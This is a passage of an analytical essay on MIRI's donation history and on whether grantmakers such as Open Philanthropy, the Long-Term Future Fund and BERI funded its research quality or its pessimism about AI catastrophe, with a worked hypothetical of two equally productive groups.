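MIRI received an average of about $5.8 million a year from 2017 to 2021, excluding the two cryptocurrency gifts of 2021, and about $1.4 million a year from 2023 to 2025. Judged on those years alone, claim (b) is false for MIRI.

In early 2026, Moskovitz and the anonymous donor gave $12.9 million. Including these gifts, and assuming that the whole SFF match also belongs to 2026, the average for 2023 to 2026 rises to about $4.6 million. That is still below the earlier average, but the two donors have already made 2026 MIRI's second-best year, and further gifts may follow before it ends.

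A few donors also dominated the earlier figures. The two cryptocurrency gifts make up a third of everything MIRI received from 2010 to 2024. Excluding those two, Open Philanthropy's four general support grants equal nearly half of MIRI's gifts from 2016 to 2021. The series mostly reflects the decisions of perhaps half a dozen people and institutions, so when one of them changes its mind, it can look like a shift among donors in general. With so few decisions, a statistical correlation would mean little, because anything that peaked in 2021 would appear to explain MIRI's income.

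MIRI also held no formal fundraising appeal between 2019 and December 2025, so the low donations of 2022 to 2024 and the rise in 2025 are poor evidence of whether donors liked its warnings.

Comparing only the year-end appeals avoids part of this problem and is more favorable to claim (b). Not counting the match, donors gave about two to three times as much in December 2025 as in the 2018 and 2019 appeals, though less than in the boom of December 2017. The match probably encouraged some donors, and ether was worth far more than in 2018 or 2019.

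MIRI's tax returns can't show how much it would have raised if it had kept to research after ChatGPT without the same yearly figures for groups whose message stayed the same. It might have received some of the new money for AI safety, or it might still have lost Open Philanthropy's support.

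## Whether funders judged the research or the pessimism

Claim (c), that donors give because of the stated level of risk, needs evidence about motives. MIRI's accounts show when money arrived but don't include donors' reasons. Some of the best evidence comes from institutions that explained their grants in writing. Open Philanthropy did so at length in 2016 and more briefly in 2017. The Long-Term Future Fund, a much smaller funder, published its reasons for giving to MIRI in 2019 and 2020.

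Most of the reasons in these explanations concern one of four things:

- the quality of the work, including how able the staff are
- its relevance, meaning how much it would do to make AI safer if it succeeded
- the grantee's view of the risk
- the grantee's conduct or reputation, including how it speaks in public and whether people trust it

Only reasons about the grantee's view of the risk would directly support claim (c). A few considerations fit none of the four, most importantly whether the grantee needs the money.

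### The Long-Term Future Fund's reasons

In early 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers divided $875,150 among 21 recipients. MIRI got $50,000, which covered about three days of its spending that year. Oliver Habryka, then one of the managers, explained the decision in the fund's *April 2019* (2019).

He thought MIRI was trying to do for intelligent agents what Alan Turing did for computation and Claude Shannon for information, by creating a basic theory that makes many powerful things easier to understand. He thought such a theory was plausibly necessary for building human-level AI that benefits people in the long run. He believed MIRI was making real progress, though he wasn't sure how fast. His example was logical induction, which had surprised him. He did not know whether it would lead to further theory, but it suggested that MIRI's methods could work, which he had previously doubted.

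Habryka also trusted MIRI's people because its core staff had worked on AI alignment when "all the incentives pulled in other directions", which he took as a strong sign of integrity. He expected them to choose well in other cases where the best action went unrewarded. If MIRI did something strange and he could not see why, he thought it would often turn out to be right.

Habryka's other reasons were about MIRI's staff, side projects and supporters. He thought its operations team was the most competent he had dealt with. He admired its programmers, who included several early employees of successful start-ups and Edward Kmett, a well-known developer of the programming language Haskell whom MIRI had recently hired. He considered LessWrong, Yudkowsky's essays and fan fiction, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, among the main reasons a community concerned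 with existential risk existed. He was also reassured that Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and others he trusted had funded MIRI.

Despite this praise, Habryka recommended only $50,000 because MIRI's finances were already solid. He was unsure whether this was the right policy. If a few projects do most of the good, a funder might do better to keep funding the one it thinks is best, even after that project has covered its basic needs. But he doubted that he could reliably identify the best projects, and he saw value in funding many groups to learn which ones work. He also worried that too much money can lead an organization to hire too fast, lose focus and attract people who mainly want the money.

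CFAR received $150,000 in the same round, although Habryka had serious doubts about it. All its founding staff had left, and he feared its workshops were getting worse. But it had skipped its usual fundraiser, and he thought it might have to lay off many of its staff without a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund gave three times as much to the organization he was less confident in, so the size of the grants did not reflect his opinion of the two.

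A year later, Helen Toner wrote the explanation for the fund's $100,000 grant to MIRI. MIRI and the career advice charity 80,000 Hours received the two largest grants in a round of $488,350. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), Toner called MIRI "a challenging organization to evaluate" because much of its public work fitted no existing discipline, and the case for that work's importance depended on guesses about how AI research would develop. MIRI was also keeping much of its research private.

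Toner still thought there was enough evidence that MIRI was doing good work. She cited the team's record, the quality of some recent hires and signs that MIRI could impress established outside reviewers. The best sign was that The Journal of Philosophy, a leading journal, had accepted one of MIRI's papers on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

Neither Habryka nor Toner mentioned how likely MIRI thought a catastrophe was. This is some evidence against claim (c), but the managers were close enough to MIRI that they may have taken the danger for granted and seen little need to write that they shared its concern. In his explanation of the CFAR grant, Habryka wrote that the arguments for AI risk were hard to test but held up logically and philosophically. He also said that some of the people choosing the grants had come into the community through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter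 fan fiction. The Long-Term Future Fund arranged for MIRI's researchers to assess the work of three people it was giving $30,000 each.

### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's grants

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) gave MIRI more than the Long-Term Future Fund did, but the surviving records of its grants give amounts and dates but no reasons. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, MIRI received $100,000 in September 2017 and another $100,000 during its fundraiser that December. MIRI announced a further $600,000 in April 2019 and $300,000 in 2020. The four grants total $1.1 million, about 5 percent of all gifts to MIRI from 2017 to 2020.

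Andrew Critch, who co-founded BERI in 2017, had earlier been a research fellow at MIRI, according to his biography on the Survival and Flourishing Fund website. He knew MIRI's research and staff firsthand, so he could have supported MIRI because he admired its research, shared its pessimism or trusted his former colleagues.

Tallinn gave about $5 million to BERI's grants program in December 2017, and the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* puts his total support for BERI at more than $7 million by July 2022, so some of the money BERI gave MIRI was probably his. He had respected Yudkowsky's warnings since at least 2011, so he was probably motivated by concern about the danger. But BERI chose the recipients, and its other grants don't suggest that it gave more money to groups with bleaker forecasts. It announced its first grant to MIRI alongside one of the same size to the Future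 of Life Institute. In December 2017 and January 2018 it gave CFAR $900,000, mostly to help it buy a building.

### Sorting the reasons

The table shows how each funder's published reasons counted for or against MIRI.

| Grant | Quality | Relevance | View of the risk | Conduct or reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | Mostly against | Against, tentatively | For, as a source of diversity | Mixed |
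| Open Philanthropy, 2017 | For, after one expert's praise | Doubtful, with a chance of great value | Possibly for, as one of MIRI's "distinctive perspectives" | Less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2019 | For | For | Not mentioned | Strongly for |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2020 | For | Hard to judge | Not mentioned | Secrecy made it harder to evaluate |
| BERI, 2017 to 2020 | No reason found | No reason found | No reason found | No reason found |

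Open Philanthropy is the only one of these funders that clearly counted pessimism in MIRI's favor, and it did so without endorsing MIRI's forecast. The most common reason for giving was the quality of the research, and a change in perceived quality is the clearest explanation for the increase in funding in 2017. Open Philanthropy offered no new reasons in 2019.

### The case that funders can separate the two

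A reviewer for The Journal of Philosophy could judge MIRI's argument about how to make decisions without having any opinion about AI. Open Philanthropy also judged the research and the pessimism separately in 2016, when it marked the research down but counted MIRI's pessimism as an advantage. If its staff had criticized the research only because they disliked the forecasts, they would have had no reason to praise the pessimism in the same document.

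In 2019 Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on impact measures, which are ways to stop an AI from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Habryka thought this research was very unlikely to solve the central problems of AI alignment, and said he was endorsing how Turner worked rather than the direction of his research. He admired the way Turner had taught himself the mathematics, published his ideas early and asked for criticism. Other researchers whose judgment Habryka trusted were also excited about Turner's results.

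Funders can also judge a warning separately from how it is delivered. The Long-Term Future Fund paid Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos explaining AI alignment. Habryka liked that Miles presented alignment as a technical problem and didn't divide researchers into good and bad. Open Philanthropy's complaint that MIRI was undiplomatic could have applied to a group with a much milder forecast.

### The case that they cannot

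The relevance of research is harder to judge without a view of the future. Open Philanthropy's advisors thought Agent Foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Someone who expected slower progress, or a different kind of AI, could have found the same papers more useful. Toner had the same difficulty with MIRI in 2020.

Fear of extinction was part of the case for another Long-Term Future Fund grant, this one for a technical project. In 2019 the fund gave $30,000 to Anand Srinivasan, who wanted to prove what particular AI systems can and can't represent internally. AlphaGo, for example, a program that plays the board game Go, can represent only patterns on the board and possible future moves, so it can't think about taking over the world. Researchers usually judge by intuition whether a system is limited in this way. Alex Zhu, the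 fund manager who recommended the grant, argued that intuition is not good enough if AI might improve so fast that a single rogue system could kill everyone.

A reader who expects gradual progress and small, correctable accidents has less reason to pay for such proofs. Zhu's case for the project's relevance depended partly on his view of the danger, so an outsider could not remove that view without weakening the rest of his argument.

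But pessimism doesn't always make a funder value this kind of research more. A funder who expects deep learning to produce superhuman AI in ten years, and expects that AI to kill everyone, could still reject Agent Foundations because its results would come too late. Yudkowsky and Soares lost hope in MIRI's main research push and gave up on it in 2020. How relevant the research seems usually depends on when and how someone expects advanced AI to arrive, and people who agree on that can still disagree about the chance of catastrophe.

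Pessimism also affected how much research funders could see. In its 2018 update on research directions, MIRI announced that it would keep new results private unless it decided to release them, a policy now called closed-by-default research. It wanted to avoid speeding up dangerous AI. A group that expected companies to solve the safety problem in time would have had less reason to accept the policy's drawbacks.

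MIRI's decision to stop publishing most of its results made its research harder for funders to judge. MIRI reported that its research "continued apace" in 2018, but donors had to take much of this on trust. When Habryka wanted an example of MIRI's progress in 2019, he chose logical induction, which MIRI had published more than two years earlier. In the 2020 round, Matt Wage, another manager of the fund, supported the research group Rethink Priorities partly because it published results often, so outsiders could soon tell whether they were good.

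A funder who refused MIRI because it had too little to read could honestly say that the refusal was about evidence of quality, but MIRI's forecast was one reason that evidence was missing. MIRI still received funding while withholding research. The Long-Term Future Fund gave it twice as much in 2020 as in 2019, and more than it gave Rethink Priorities. But withholding research made reputation more important, because funders who can't read the research have to decide whether to trust the researchers. A new group with the same policy would lack MIRI's long history.

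The type of grant also matters, because a funder can judge a finished paper or a specific project largely on its merits. Every grant for which Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund published its reasons was for general support or had no restrictions, so these funders were also paying for whatever MIRI decided to do next. MIRI's view of the risk would influence what it studied, what it published and whether it continued to do research.

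### Two groups with the same papers

Suppose two research groups submit identical papers to a foundation and each ask for $500,000 in general support. They have equally experienced staff and the same finances. One group puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and the other at 95 percent.

The foundation should rate the papers equal in quality, because their proofs and experiments are the same. The easiest way to ensure this is to hide the authors' names and forecasts from the reviewers. A reviewer who finds the 95 percent forecast ridiculous may read the proofs with more suspicion. The foundation could still reach different opinions of the two teams, since a forecast is also evidence of a team's judgment.

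The papers' relevance should also be the same, because it depends on the foundation's beliefs, not the authors'. If the foundation thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and that the research would prevent one in a hundred catastrophes, the research lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the pessimistic group persuades the foundation that the risk is 95 percent, the research lowers it by 0.95 points, and the same papers become 9.5 times as valuable.

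However, the group may persuade the foundation that the safety problem is extremely hard. If the foundation then expects the research to prevent only one catastrophe in a thousand, the benefit falls to 0.095 points, slightly less than at the start. Believing the pessimists could therefore make the foundation either more or less willing to pay for their papers.

Even if the foundation never changes its mind about the risk, one group's future work could be more relevant to it than the other's. The group that puts the risk at 95 percent might keep its next results secret or abandon research for a political campaign. A foundation that wants published research would then have a reason to prefer the other group, though restricting the money to a particular project would remove most of that reason.

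The groups' views of the risk differ by design, and a foundation might reward the pessimists for agreeing with it or for making the field more diverse, or penalize them for overconfidence. The pessimists need not behave differently from the others, because they might be courteous and discuss their forecast only when asked. Even so, journalists would probably find their higher estimate of the risk more interesting, so a foundation that avoids controversy might worry more about its reputation if it funded them.

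Now suppose that the foundation gives the optimists $400,000 and the pessimists $250,000. To explain the difference of $150,000, outsiders would need to know:

- how reviewers rated the papers before they learned who wrote them
- when and how the foundation expects advanced AI to arrive, and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is
- what it expects each group to do with the money
- what it thinks of each group's forecast, separately from any complaint about the group's behavior
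- how many dollars each of these judgments added or took away

The foundation might record that it cut the grant by $100,000 because it expected the pessimists to publish less, and by another $50,000 because it feared bad publicity. Outsiders would then know that it had not directly penalized the forecast. They could still argue that the forecast cost the group the whole $150,000, because it caused both problems. Better records would show how the pessimism affected the grant, but people could still disagree about whether to call that a judgment of the pessimism or of its consequences.

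No funder of MIRI seems to have published enough to show whether it was judging the research or the pessimism. Open Philanthropy came closest in 2016, but it didn't say how much of its grant each of its reasons accounted for, or how much it would have given a less pessimistic group with the same papers.

### Reasons that funders leave out

Funders' published reasons may not be their real ones. Habryka began his 2019 explanations by admitting that some of the grants had "more publicly defensible" arguments than the ones that had persuaded him. He said he had tried to give his actual reasons instead, and apologized that some would be hard to understand. A more cautious funder could have published only the defensible arguments, and readers would not have known. Habryka later accused Open Philanthropy of having conditions for funding that it would never state.

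A written explanation may also give the views of only one of the people who made the decision. At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers combined independent votes with discussion, and the person most excited about a grant usually wrote the explanation. Habryka's account of the MIRI grant is therefore probably more favorable than his colleagues' accounts would have been, and one of them could have supported MIRI because of its forecasts without anyone recording that reason.

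Some funders publish hardly any reasons for their grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $20,000 for MIRI and $100,000 for the Future of Life Institute, and gives the purpose of MIRI's grant only as general support. The fund said it might have used some randomization to choose between borderline grants that did not all fit its budget, so luck could be part of the explanation if MIRI's grant was one of them.

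Refusals are the largest gap in the evidence, because funders mostly explain the grants they make. Habryka thought funders in effective altruism gave little feedback to the organizations they turned down, usually because they lacked the time. A group rejected for being too pessimistic might never learn that this was the reason.
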